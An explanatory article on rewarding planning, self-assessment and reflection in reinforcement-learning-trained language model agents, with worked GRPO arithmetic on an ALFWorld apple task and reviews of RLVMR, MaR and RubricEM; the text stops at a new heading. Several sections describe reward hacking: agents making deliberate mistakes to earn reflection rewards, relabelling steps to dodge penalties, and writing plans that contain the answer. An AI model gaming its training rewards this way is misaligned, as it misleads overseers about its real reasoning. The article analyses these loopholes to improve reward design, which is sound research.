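# Rewarding planning, self-assessment and reflection in language model agents

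## What it means to reward how an agent plans and reflects

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. At each step, it issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and decides what to do next. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score usually depends only on whether the task succeeded. A metacognitive reward depends on how the agent plans, how well it judges its own progress, or what it learns from its mistakes, either in addition to task success or instead of it.

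The argument for rewarding planning and reflection is that a long attempt mixes good decisions with bad ones, and a single score for success at the end does not separate them. The argument against is that a program can check whether a simulated task succeeded, but the quality of a plan is a matter of judgement, and an agent in training can learn to exploit a poor judge.

### An apple, a microwave and a side table

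*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that an agent explores through text. In one of its six task types, the agent must heat an object and put it somewhere. This involves six sub-goals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the right place, and put it down. After each command, the simulator returns a line or two of description, or "Nothing happens" if the command failed.

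*SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript of an agent working on one of these tasks, "heat some apple and put it in sidetable". The agent is a small version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and the kitchen has eleven cabinets, two countertops and two dining tables to search. The agent finds bread, an egg and a lettuce on the first dining table, then a potato on a countertop. It finds an apple on the second dining table, heats it in the microwave and carries it to the side table. Suppose its eighth command completes the task by putting the apple down. The whole attempt, from the first command to the last, is called a rollout, or in many papers a trajectory.

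At each step the agent writes some reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then one command. Only the command goes to the simulator. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for agents in general, between text that leaves the world unchanged and actions that fetch information or change something. Plans and reflections are text, so they affect a reward for success only through the commands that follow.

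An outcome reward for this task is 1 if a hot apple ends up on the side table and 0 if not. A process reward is given for steps along the way, such as picking up the apple. Zhang and colleagues' general reward formula for agents allows both. It gives a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for progress at a particular step, and zero everywhere else. A metacognitive reward is a process reward for a step in which the agent plans, assesses itself or reflects.

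Rewarding partial progress takes care. Shridhar and colleagues also report a partial score, the share of a goal's conditions that hold at the end. A cold potato on the countertop scores one third for the goal "put a hot potato on the countertop". In the transcript's kitchen, another apple is already on the side table when the agent gets there. A scorer that rewarded any apple on the side table would give the agent credit for that one, even though the agent had done nothing to put it there.

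### How training turns a result into credit

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the attempts with one another. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, write out the version for agents that act over many steps. Each rollout gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

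advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in that rollout more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

Take a group of four. The transcript supplies the first rollout, and the other three are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic.

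| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches two wrong places, then finds, heats and delivers the apple | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Plans well, goes straight to the apple and heats it, then leaves it on the wrong table | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Carries the apple to the side table cold | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Opens cabinets until it runs out of steps | 0 | −0.58 |

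The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 gives +1.5 and −0.5, which doesn't affect what follows.) A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. With one success in eight, the group size that Liang and colleagues used, the advantages are +2.65 and −0.38. Rewarding a success with 10 points instead of 1 makes no difference, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

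The problem, visible in the last column, is that good and bad steps in a rollout get the same credit. The two fruitless stops in rollout 1 get +1.73, the same as heating the apple, and the direct route to the apple in rollout 2 gets −0.58, the same as abandoning it on the wrong table. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that whenever the only reward arrives at the end, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it is filler or part of a decisive step. (Their formula omits the division by the standard deviation, which affects the size of the credit but not its uniformity.) *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment", where credit assignment means working out which steps of a long attempt deserve credit for its result. Strictly, the advantage pushes every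 token equally only while the model being trained is still the one that produced the rollouts. Once the model has changed, a safeguard in the method mutes some of the updates, but not according to which steps were useful.

Cheng and colleagues found that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 65.3% of the steps in successful rollouts did not meaningfully advance the task, but GRPO rewarded them anyway. In failed rollouts, about 22.0% of the steps did advance the task, and GRPO penalised them. These figures probably overstate the waste a little because they rely on hindsight. An agent that doesn't know where the apple is has to search for it, so checking an empty countertop is more bad luck than bad judgement. Even so, when the training signal is wrong about that many steps, it takes many rollouts to average out the errors.

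If all four rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent learns nothing from the group, apart from minor effects of side terms such as the penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The same is true when all four succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. Mishra and colleagues point out a benefit of this, which is that GRPO automatically concentrates on tasks the model completes only some of the time. But on a long task, a weak agent may fail so often that it learns nothing from most groups.

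Adding a bonus for a good plan to the rollout's total reward can still leave that plan penalized. If rollout 2 gets an extra 0.2 for its plan, the four rewards become 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.70, −0.24, −0.73 and −0.73. Rollout 2's advantage is less negative than before, but it is still negative at every step, so training still makes the good plan less likely. If all four rollouts fail and one gets the same bonus, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale, so the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. The agent now learns from a group with no successes, but it learns to write plans that score well, and the advantage is as large as for a real success. Mishra and colleagues raise a related objection about which steps get credit. When GRPO is used with rewards at several steps, it credits later steps with rewards that the agent had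 already earned before taking them.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can credit individual steps without process rewards. It trains the agent alongside a critic, a model that estimates at each point how well the attempt is likely to end. A step that improves the estimate gets credit even if the reward comes much later. In the experiments of Liang and colleagues with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, PPO solved 95.8% of ALFWorld tasks and GRPO 77.6%. Their own method, which uses one model as both agent and critic, reached 96.1%. Cheng and colleagues use no critic and instead merge the rollouts of a group into a single map of situations. They credit a step by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal, so the direct route in rollout 2 would earn credit. Liang and colleagues list this method at 95.3%.

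These methods start from task success (plus, in the runs of Liang and colleagues, a small penalty for invalid commands) and distribute the credit better, but none of them scores a plan or a reflection. Critics need extra memory, which is why GRPO dropped them, and merging rollouts works only where the same situation recurs. Still, plain GRPO is a weak baseline on ALFWorld, and when a metacognitive reward beats it there, the gain could come from finer credit assignment of any kind.

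### Metacognition in psychology and in agents

The word metacognition comes from psychology. In *Metacognition as Reward*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) build a training reward on the idea. They trace it to John Flavell's 1979 work and define it as "cognition about cognition", meaning knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor and regulate it. In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave the idea the form that most later work uses. They separated an object level, where thinking about the task happens, from a meta level, which holds a representation of that thinking. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the flow back. For example, a student is monitoring when she realises that she cannot recall a chapter, and exercising control when she decides to read it again.

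In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) count planning and the evaluation of strategies as regulation, and note that people judge their own performance before, during and after a task. An agent can write something comparable at each of these moments. Before acting, it can write a plan, which is control. The first reasoning text in the apple transcript is a plan: find an apple, heat it, put it on the side table. While acting, the agent can write an estimate of how it is doing, which is monitoring. It does this in a rudimentary way at the third step, when it writes "I did not encounter an apple yet". After a failure, it can write a reflection on what went wrong, for example that it delivered the apple cold and should go to the microwave first next time. This is also monitoring, and it becomes control if the next attempt goes differently.

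Agents clearly need some sense of their own progress. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent to imitate a rule-based expert. It tended to keep repeating a failed command because the response, "Nothing happens", didn't indicate the cause. They worked around this by having the agent try alternative wordings whenever a command failed. An agent with some sense of its own progress would notice the loop and might conclude that the wording wasn't the problem.

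Liu and colleagues write that the borrowed word has no clear definition for language models, and that authors often use it only to mean that a model reflects on its output and revises it. Here it refers to what the agent writes down, and leaves open whether any inner awareness lies behind the text. Writing a plan also does not guarantee that the plan has any influence. In the set-up of Liang and colleagues, the prompt for each new step repeats recent observations and commands but not the agent's earlier reasoning, so the plan from step 1 is no longer in the prompt at step 2. It can shape later steps only through the command it led to, or if the agent works it out again.

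### Process supervision and Reflexion

The best-known precedent for rewarding steps instead of results comes from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school word problems. The two produced about as many correct answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems. They paid people to label individual steps of model-written solutions and trained a reward model on the labels. It picked out correct solutions more reliably than a reward model trained only on final answers.

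Much of the progress in reasoning models since then has instead come from outcome rewards, where a program checks the answer or runs the code. Chen and colleagues describe this as one of the two main approaches today. In the other, a model scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Step-level feedback is now also used for agents, whose attempts are longer and succeed less often. Mishra and colleagues call reward models that score each step "a natural remedy" for GRPO's practice of giving every step the same credit. Language models now make these judgements in place of human labellers. Chen and colleagues, for example, use one language model to list the knowledge each question requires and another to score whether the model under training identified that knowledge and followed its own plan.

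Work on reflection began separately, without any training. In Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, an agent that fails a task writes a summary of its errors and reads it before trying again. The model's parameters stay fixed, so all the improvement comes from the added text. Liang and colleagues include Reflexion in their comparisons, along with ReAct, a prompting method in which the agent reasons before each command but writes no reflections. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ReAct solved 31.2% of ALFWorld tasks and Reflexion solved 42.7%. On the heat-and-place tasks alone, the figures were 13.2% and 30.9%. These results suggest that written reflection helps even a fairly small model, though they are single figures without error bars.

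Training helps much more. GRPO raised the same model to 77.6% overall and 74.7% on heat-and-place, without any reflections. Prompting also limits the quality of the reflections to what the model can already do. *Meta-Thinking in LLMs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model's feedback to itself is unreliable without outside help. In ALFWorld, the agent learns from the simulator that its attempt failed, but it still has to work out why. Researchers have since begun to combine the two approaches by using reinforcement learning to improve the written reflections, which requires a way to score them.

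### Where the score can come from

One source of reward is a rule. A short program can check something about a step without understanding it. For example, if the agent says it is exploring, the program can check whether it opened a new cabinet. RLVMR scores labelled steps of this sort. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they can only test what their author thought of, and it is hard to write a rule that checks whether a plan is good.

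A grader is a second language model that reads the agent's work during training and scores it, often against a rubric. It can try to tell good plans from poor ones. For example, it could recognise that "find an apple, heat it, deliver it" is a sound plan and that "go to the side table and look around" is a poor one. Its scores are only as good as its judgement, and each one requires another model call.

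A reflection can also earn a reward based on the agent's next attempt. After failing, the agent writes down what went wrong and tries again, and the reflection is rewarded if the retry succeeds. Nobody has to define a good reflection, but the method requires a second rollout, and the reward is somewhat noisy because a retry may succeed by luck or fail despite good advice.

A self-assessment can be compared with the known result. If the agent writes after four steps that it has a 90% chance of success, and the apple never reaches the side table, the estimate was poor and can be given a low score. This doesn't require anyone to judge the text itself. But it rewards accurate estimates rather than acting on them, so an agent that correctly predicted its own failure every time would get full marks.

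All four sources reward something that usually accompanies success but is not success itself, and training strengthens whatever is rewarded. An agent can therefore learn to write plans and reflections that score well while its performance on the task stays the same or gets worse. This is a form of reward hacking.

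## Rewards computed by rule from labelled steps

In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that outcome rewards produce agents that find solutions without learning to reason coherently. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable meta-reasoning rewards, uses a program instead of a grader to compute a metacognitive reward. The agent labels its own steps, for example as planning, exploration or reflection, and the program rewards labelled actions that contribute to solving the problem. Training combines these rewards with the task result.

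### From a label to a training signal

The agent first has to learn the labels. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of the RLVMR researchers, describe one way to teach them in *Think Fast and Slow*. Their method, CogRouter, labels each step with one of four depths of thought, from an instinctive response to strategic planning. They collected successful rollouts from OpenAI's GPT-4o, picked a depth at random for each step, and had GPT-4o write reasoning of that depth to go with the command. They then trained a smaller model to imitate the result. The random choice gave the smaller model equal practice at all four depths, but it also meant that GPT-4o wrote the reasoning after choosing the command that the reasoning appears to lead to.

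The following simple rules for ALFWorld are made up for illustration. A step scores 1 if it passes the check for its label and 0 if not.

| Label | Check | What the program looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The rollout ends in success | The task result |
| Exploring | The command leads to a place the agent has not yet visited | A list of visited places |
| Reflecting | The previous command failed, and this one is different and works | The response "Nothing happens" |
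| Monitoring | None, so the score is always 0 | Nothing |

A scheme like this also needs a penalty for steps with a missing or garbled label, because the program can't score them. The penalty can be a small deduction at that step. Yang and colleagues use a much stricter penalty, multiplying the task result by a format score that drops to 0 if any step in the rollout has the wrong form.

In rollout 1 of the apple task, the agent searches two wrong places and still succeeds. We can add two mistakes so that more of the rules apply: the agent returns to a table it has already searched, and it tries to heat the apple before it reaches the microwave.

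| Step | Command | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the first dining table | Planning | 1 (the rollout succeeds) |
| 2 | Go to a countertop | Exploring | 1 (new place) |
| 3 | Return to the first dining table | Exploring | 0 (already visited) |
| 4 | Go to the second dining table | Exploring | 1 (new place) |
| 5 | Take the apple | Monitoring | 0 |
| 6 | Heat the apple (fails) | Monitoring | 0 |
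| 7 | Go to the microwave | Reflecting | 1 (works after a failure) |
| 8–10 | Heat the apple, go to the side table, put the apple down | Monitoring | 0 |

The steps that actually complete the task score nothing here, so they depend entirely on the outcome reward.

Some checks are easier to pass than others, so it makes sense to compare each step only with steps that have the same label, across all the rollouts in the group. Suppose the four rollouts contain ten exploring steps, and six of them reach new places. The mean score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, which gives a new place an advantage of +0.82 and a repeat visit −1.22. Training can then mix this step advantage with the advantage of the whole rollout, which was +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. With equal weights, the results are:

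| Exploring step | In the successful rollout | In a failed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| New place | +1.27 | +0.12 |
| Repeat visit | +0.25 | −0.90 |

Useful searching now earns credit even when the agent later fails. If all four rollouts fail, their exploring steps still get different rewards, so the agent can learn something from the group. Repeat visits in a successful rollout still get slightly positive credit, but much less than before.

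The planning rule is far less useful because the program cannot evaluate a plan, so it scores each planning step by the rollout's outcome. If each rollout has one planning step, the four planning scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are then +1.73 for the 1 and −0.58 for each 0, the same as for the outcome, so the rule adds no information about the plan. The agent in rollout 2 planned well and then left the apple on the wrong table, but its plan still gets −0.58.

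### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested RLVMR on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a text simulator with elementary-school science tasks such as measuring a melting point. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 83.6% on the hardest split of unseen tasks.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the splits and lists the results for a smaller model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. At the easiest level, the agent trains on all six ALFWorld task types and is tested on familiar kinds of objects in new positions. At the middle level, it is tested on objects and instructions absent from training. At the hardest level, it trains on four task types and is tested on the other two. ScienceWorld has three similar levels. The figures are success rates in percent.

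| Test | GRPO, outcome reward only | GRPO, outcome averaged with step scores | GiGPO | RLVMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, easiest | 76.6 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 89.1 |
| ALFWorld, middle | 71.1 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| ALFWorld, hardest | 29.7 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 56.3 |
| ScienceWorld, easiest | 21.1 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 46.9 |
| ScienceWorld, middle | 13.7 | 31.3 | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| ScienceWorld, hardest | 10.9 | 18.0 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

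GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization) adds step-level credit to GRPO without labels, by comparing actions the agent took in the same situation. RLVMR beats GiGPO at every level and nearly doubles the success rate of plain GRPO on new ALFWorld task types. RLVMR trained for 100 epochs and the GRPO runs for 150, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

The lead on the two easier ALFWorld levels is uncertain, though. Cheng, Li and colleagues ran GRPO themselves but copied the figures for GiGPO and RLVMR from the RLVMR paper. *MileGPO* (2026), which also uses the 1.5-billion-parameter model, lists GiGPO at 92.1% on familiar ALFWorld scenes and 90.2% on unfamiliar ones, which would put GiGPO ahead of RLVMR on both. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), which uses a training curriculum, reports 90.1% for a model of the same size and 96.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Other methods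 therefore do at least as well on familiar kinds of tasks.

The main evidence for RLVMR is its lead over GiGPO on unfamiliar task types, which is 8.3 points on ALFWorld and 21.8 on ScienceWorld. But the figures for the small model have no error bars, and later papers have tended to quote RLVMR's results instead of rerunning the method. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), for example, lists the 83.6% "for context only" and warns that protocols, training budgets and splits differ between papers.

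The two GRPO columns of the table come closest to isolating the effect of the step scores. Cheng, Li and colleagues had their agent label its actions in the style of RLVMR, and a program scored each step by a simple text match between the action and its label. They averaged these scores within each third of the rollout, then averaged the three results with task success. Adding the step scores raised success on ALFWorld by 11.5 points at the easiest level and 14.3 at the middle level, where the agent had practised the same types of task. On new task types the gain was 0.8 points, well within the noise of four training runs.

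RLVMR did much better on new task types, but it differs from this simpler version both in how it checks steps and in how it uses the scores, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. There is some evidence that how the scores are used matters a lot. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a small model to search for a better formula, using the same step scores. The search took 128 short training runs and found a formula that reached 65.0% on the new ALFWorld task types. Such experiments are noisy. For example, one formula that came up twice in a single search scored 85.9% on validation tasks the first time and 89.8% the second.

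Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute their gains to better reasoning, citing fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, which matters because a reward on written labels could easily have changed only the text. It is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because an agent rewarded for reaching new places and recovering from errors can learn to avoid repeats as a habit.

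### Empty behaviour that passes the checks

The rules in the apple example compute rewards from labels, commands and the simulator's responses, not from the reasoning itself. An agent could write nonsense under the label "reflecting" and still get the full reward if its next command worked.

Each rule also has its own loophole. The exploring rule rewards an agent for visiting six more cabinets after it has found the apple. The reflecting rule rewards recovery from a mistake, so an agent can get the reward by making an easy mistake on purpose and then correcting it. For example, it could try to heat the apple at the dining table, write that it should have used the microwave, and go there. An agent that went straight to the microwave would get no reward for reflection. The planning rule gives "I will now complete the task" the same score as a careful list of sub-goals if the rollout succeeds.

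No rule checks steps labelled as monitoring, so the agent can improve its score just by changing a label. In the successful rollout, a repeat visit labelled as exploring had a combined advantage of +0.25. If the agent labels the same visit as monitoring, its step advantage is 0, because every monitoring step has the same score, and the combined advantage rises to +0.87. A rule against repeat visits under any label would close this gap, but the label would then make no difference.

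The outcome reward limits how far this can go. An agent that keeps visiting cabinets until it runs out of steps loses the reward for success, and the drop in redundant actions suggests that RLVMR's agents did not do this. However, the protection depends on the formula. In one formula from the search by Cheng, Li and colleagues, completing the task could never raise the reward. An agent could fail the task and get the maximum reward if its labels in the last third of the rollout matched perfectly. The agent trained on this formula completed none of the validation tasks.

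*Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most process rewards are "correlational", meaning that they reward steps that look like reflection or verification without estimating whether those steps contributed to success. It proposes intervening on a step, for instance by deleting or replacing it, to estimate how much the step contributed to the verified result. In the apple task, deleting an empty plan should not change the agent's chances of success, so the plan would earn no reward.

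### Why the rules depend on a simulator

ALFWorld suits this approach unusually well. Every place has a name, and a failed command always gets the same response, so a program can track visits and failures without understanding the task. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) reports automatic counts of repetition in unfamiliar scenes. An agent trained with GiGPO had a revisit rate of 35.4%, and 20.8% of its observations were duplicates. For the agent trained with the paper's own method, the figures were 22.1% and 9.4%, and its success rate was about 12 points higher. In this simulator, at least, less repetition goes along with more success, so penalising repetition is reasonable.

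Some of this carries over to agents that use software tools, because a program can spot an identical call or an error message. In dialogue tasks with simulated users, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) suggests that GRPO reinforced repeated tool calls because it gives every turn the same credit. This occurred when GRPO followed a supervised phase, and GRPO did better without that phase. The paper tentatively attributes this to the supervised phase narrowing the agent's exploration. Teaching an agent a set of labels could also narrow its exploration, so a fair test of labelled rewards would give the baseline the same supervised training. Repetition is also a less reliable sign of waste in tool use than in ALFWorld, since an agent may check a booking twice in case it has changed.

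Research and writing tasks don't provide even the basic facts these rules need. When an agent writes a report on river pollution, for example, a tenth web page counts as a new place but may be worthless, and the agent may need to reread the first page instead. If it puts a false sentence in its draft, it gets no response like "Nothing happens" to mark the mistake. A program could count the sources or check for a heading called "Plan", but these checks cover only the form of the work, and an agent can pass them without doing the work any better.

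Rules that reward form can lower accuracy in mathematics. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with four checks: whether the final answer was right, whether it was in a box, whether the text contained markers such as "Step 1", and whether the right answer appeared anywhere. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, rewarding the average of the four lowered accuracy on MATH from 59.1% to 54.9%. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 82.9% to 83.6%. They conclude that the model improved its formatting at the expense of its reasoning. The step markers don't explain the whole drop on MATH, since rewarding only the right answer and the box lowered accuracy to 56.8%.

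CogRouter keeps the labels but doesn't need a separate rule for each. For every step of a successful rollout, Yang and colleagues generate new reasoning at each of the four depths while keeping the command fixed. They then measure the probability the model assigns to that command after each version, and give a larger share of the rollout's advantage to the depths that make it more probable. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this reached an average success rate of 82.3% on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, 14 points above GRPO, and used 62% fewer tokens. The model trained with GRPO had drifted towards using the deepest level of thought at every step, including routine ones such as walking through a door it had just opened.

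This method doesn't need a list of visited places, so it could in principle work outside a simulator, as long as something can confirm that the task succeeded. But it has its own loophole, because reasoning that simply names the next command makes that command very probable, even if the reasoning contains no thought.

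## Graders that score plans, stages of work and written lessons

Two systems published in May 2026 use graders instead of rules to score what a model writes during training. Metacognition-as-Reward (MaR) scores the knowledge and the plan a model writes down before answering a question. RubricEM scores each stage of a research agent's work on the web and the lessons the agent writes afterwards.

### How MaR scores knowledge and plans

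Chen and colleagues designed MaR as a single reward for many kinds of question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had trained models in medicine and science using a separate rubric for each question. Chen and colleagues object that such rubrics take a lot of work to design and don't show which habits of reasoning are worth encouraging in general. MaR applies the same criteria to every rollout: whether the model identified the knowledge it needed, followed its own plan and got the right answer.

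The model is prompted to begin its response with a numbered list of the facts and rules the question calls for, followed by a plan in short steps. If it gets stuck or notices that it left something out, it can add a "lookback" before giving its answer. There it states what it is missing and what it has found, which is limited to what it can recall or work out because it has no search tool.

Before training starts, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 writes a list of the knowledge units that each question requires. During training, a grader compares each rollout with the list and returns five values, which go into three formulas:

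knowledge score = (k + r) ÷ n

plan-following score = a × (1 − λs)

correctness score = 1 if the answer is right, 0 if not

Here n is the number of units on GPT-5.1's list, k is how many of them appear in the model's own list, and r is how many the model missed at first but recovered in the lookback. The value a, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model carried out its plan. The value s is 1 if the model skipped its plan and jumped to an answer, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues set λ, the penalty for such a shortcut, to 0.3. The reward is the sum of the three scores, so its maximum is 3.

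One training question describes a one-year-old with short stature, lethargy, constipation and a goitre (a swollen thyroid gland). Blood tests show too little thyroid hormone and too much of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. According to the reference answer, the child was born with a defect in making thyroid hormone. GPT-5.1's list for this question has five units.

Suppose a model lists three of them: what the blood tests mean, what the typical symptoms are, and that a defect in hormone production usually comes with a goitre. In its lookback it recalls a fourth, that a goitre means the thyroid is present. It never mentions the fifth, that children born with a missing or misplaced thyroid usually have no goitre. The knowledge score is (3 + 1) ÷ 5 = 0.8. The answer follows the plan with one minor deviation, for which the grader's instructions suggest a = 0.75. It takes no shortcut,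 so the plan-following score is also 0.75. The correct diagnosis adds 1, so the reward is 0.8 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.55. The penalty for a shortcut is fairly mild. It would have reduced the plan-following score to 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 and the reward to 2.325.

Chen and colleagues then train with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that compares the total rewards of a group of rollouts in the same way. The problem of uniform credit therefore remains: in the thyroid example, the lookback that recovered the fourth unit gets no more credit than the filler around it. (Adding the scores with equal weight also means that a wrong answer can outrank a right one if its process scores are high enough.)

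### A plan that contains the answer

MaR doesn't score the quality of the plan. Chen and colleagues describe *a* as the consistency between the model's reasoning and its plan, but they instruct the grader only to compare the final answer with the plan and to ignore whether the answer is correct. GPT-5.1 wrote a sensible plan for each question, which could have served as a standard, but the training didn't use it. A vague plan is easy to follow, so it could score as well as a careful one.

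Chen and colleagues print one training rollout in full, and it has a version of this problem. The question asks what diethyl ether forms when it reacts with sodium metal, and the correct option is "Nothing happens". The model names this option as correct in its list of knowledge, before writing a plan, and the last step of the plan is to conclude that nothing happens. Any answer that picks this option will agree with the plan, so the plan-following score reveals little about whether planning helped. A single rollout can't show how common this is, but nothing in the formula discourages it.

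The knowledge score has a firmer basis because GPT-5.1 fixes the list in advance. MaR therefore still needs a checklist for every question, much as the method of Gunjal and colleagues does, but people don't have to write it. The lists can also disagree with the reference answers. For a question about evolution, the reference answer gives webbed feet as an example of a vestigial organ, which is doubtful at best. GPT-5.1's list names the appendix and the tailbone. A model that gave these better examples could earn full marks for knowledge and still lose the point for correctness. GPT-5.1 had instructions to reject questions with unreliable reference answers, but it did not reject this one.

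### What MaR improved

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on about 32,000 medical and scientific questions from Gunjal and colleagues' data. The models produced eight rollouts per question, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B graded them. On ten science and medical benchmarks, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% before training, 65.0% after training with DAPO on correct answers alone, and 67.6% after MaR. The smaller model's averages, calculated from its individual scores, were about 60.5%, 61.0% and 62.2%.

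In the tests, the models were prompted to answer directly, without the list and plan, so the gains don't depend on writing in the trained format. But the gains are uneven. FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science tasks, accounts for 1.1 of the larger model's 2.6-point lead over DAPO. The larger model scored 50.0% there with MaR and 39.0% with DAPO. The smaller model scored 34.0% with MaR, slightly below the 34.7% it scored before any training.

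Three of the benchmarks, including FrontierScience, score responses against rubrics. On these, training on correct answers alone lowered the larger model's average from 61.2% to 59.6%, while MaR raised it to 64.9%. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that MaR improves reasoning beyond the final answer. The result fits that explanation, but MaR also rewards models for mentioning relevant facts, which rubrics tend to reward too.

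They removed one score at a time to see which parts of the reward mattered. They also replaced the grader with the 9-billion-parameter model itself. The table gives the larger model's average accuracy in percent. The averages in the second row come from the individual benchmark scores.

| Training | Six science benchmarks | Four medical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Correct answers only (DAPO) | 64.1 | 66.4 |
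| MaR | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| MaR without the knowledge score | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| MaR without the plan-following score | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| MaR without the correctness score | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| MaR with the 9B model as grader | 65.9 | 66.6 |

Surprisingly, the model trained without the correctness score did better than the model trained on that score alone. But the knowledge score still gave the first model information about the right answers, so this result doesn't show that training can do without them. GPT-5.1 was given the reference answer when it wrote its lists, and in the thyroid example one of the five units practically gives the diagnosis. Most of the differences between the versions of MaR are also about one point, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars.

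It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the written format. Each reduced version drops a single score, so none keeps the list and the plan while rewarding only the answer. Chen and colleagues call the baseline "vanilla DAPO" and don't say whether it was trained with the same format. If it wasn't, practice at listing facts before answering might explain part of the improvement.

The comparison of graders suggests that a strong grader helps but isn't essential. With a copy of the 9-billion-parameter model as grader, MaR still achieved more than half of the gain in science and about a third of the gain in medicine. Even the small grader is given GPT-5.1's list and the reference answer, which makes grading easier because checking whether a text mentions a given fact takes less expertise than working out which facts are relevant.

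Chen and colleagues also report that the process itself improved. They gave the larger model questions about long documents, which it had not seen in training, and asked for the full format. Averaged over three datasets, the knowledge score rose by 17.2 points, the plan-following score by 10.7 and correctness by 9.8. However, Qwen3.5-397B, which had graded the training, also graded this test, so a model that had learned to produce what this grader scores highly would improve here too. The rise in correctness is the most convincing because it depends on a reference answer. In the same data, rollouts with higher knowledge scores were more often correct, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. This pattern would appear if knowledge helps, but also if easy questions raise both scores.

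Outside medicine and science, the larger model's average score on seven mathematics and two logic benchmarks also rose, from 72.7% to 75.1%. It gained 8 to 9 points on each of three recent sets of AIME competition problems, but its scores on both logic benchmarks fell slightly.

All of these tasks are questions that a model answers in one go, and Chen and colleagues leave interactive agents to future work. Extending MaR to agents wouldn't be straightforward. In the apple task, an agent most needs to know where the apple is, and it can't list that before it has looked. An agent also learns things along the way that should change its plan, so a score for sticking to the original plan could reward the wrong behaviour.

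### RubricEM's four stages

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that searches the web and academic papers to answer an open question, then writes a long report with citations. There is no single right answer to compare the report with, so even the score that stands in for task success has to come from a grader.

The agent divides its work into four stages and marks each with a tag. Take the earlier example of a report on river pollution:

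| Stage | What the agent writes or does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Analyses the request, writes a rubric for its own report and sets out the searches it intends to make |
| Research | Searches, compares the results with its rubric and plan, and searches again or changes the plan |
| Review | Matches its evidence to its rubric and outlines the report |
| Answer | Writes the report |

In its rubric, the agent might require measurements from the river and a comparison of possible sources, and warn against treating a company's press release as independent evidence. The agent writes the rubric before searching but can revise it during the Research stage.

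Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro carry out research tasks in this format and trained the smaller model to imitate about 11,000 of the results. Gemini often broke the format, for example by answering from memory without searching, so they discarded many attempts. They then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using eight rollouts per question and a smaller Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the grader.

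### Criteria from comparing rollouts

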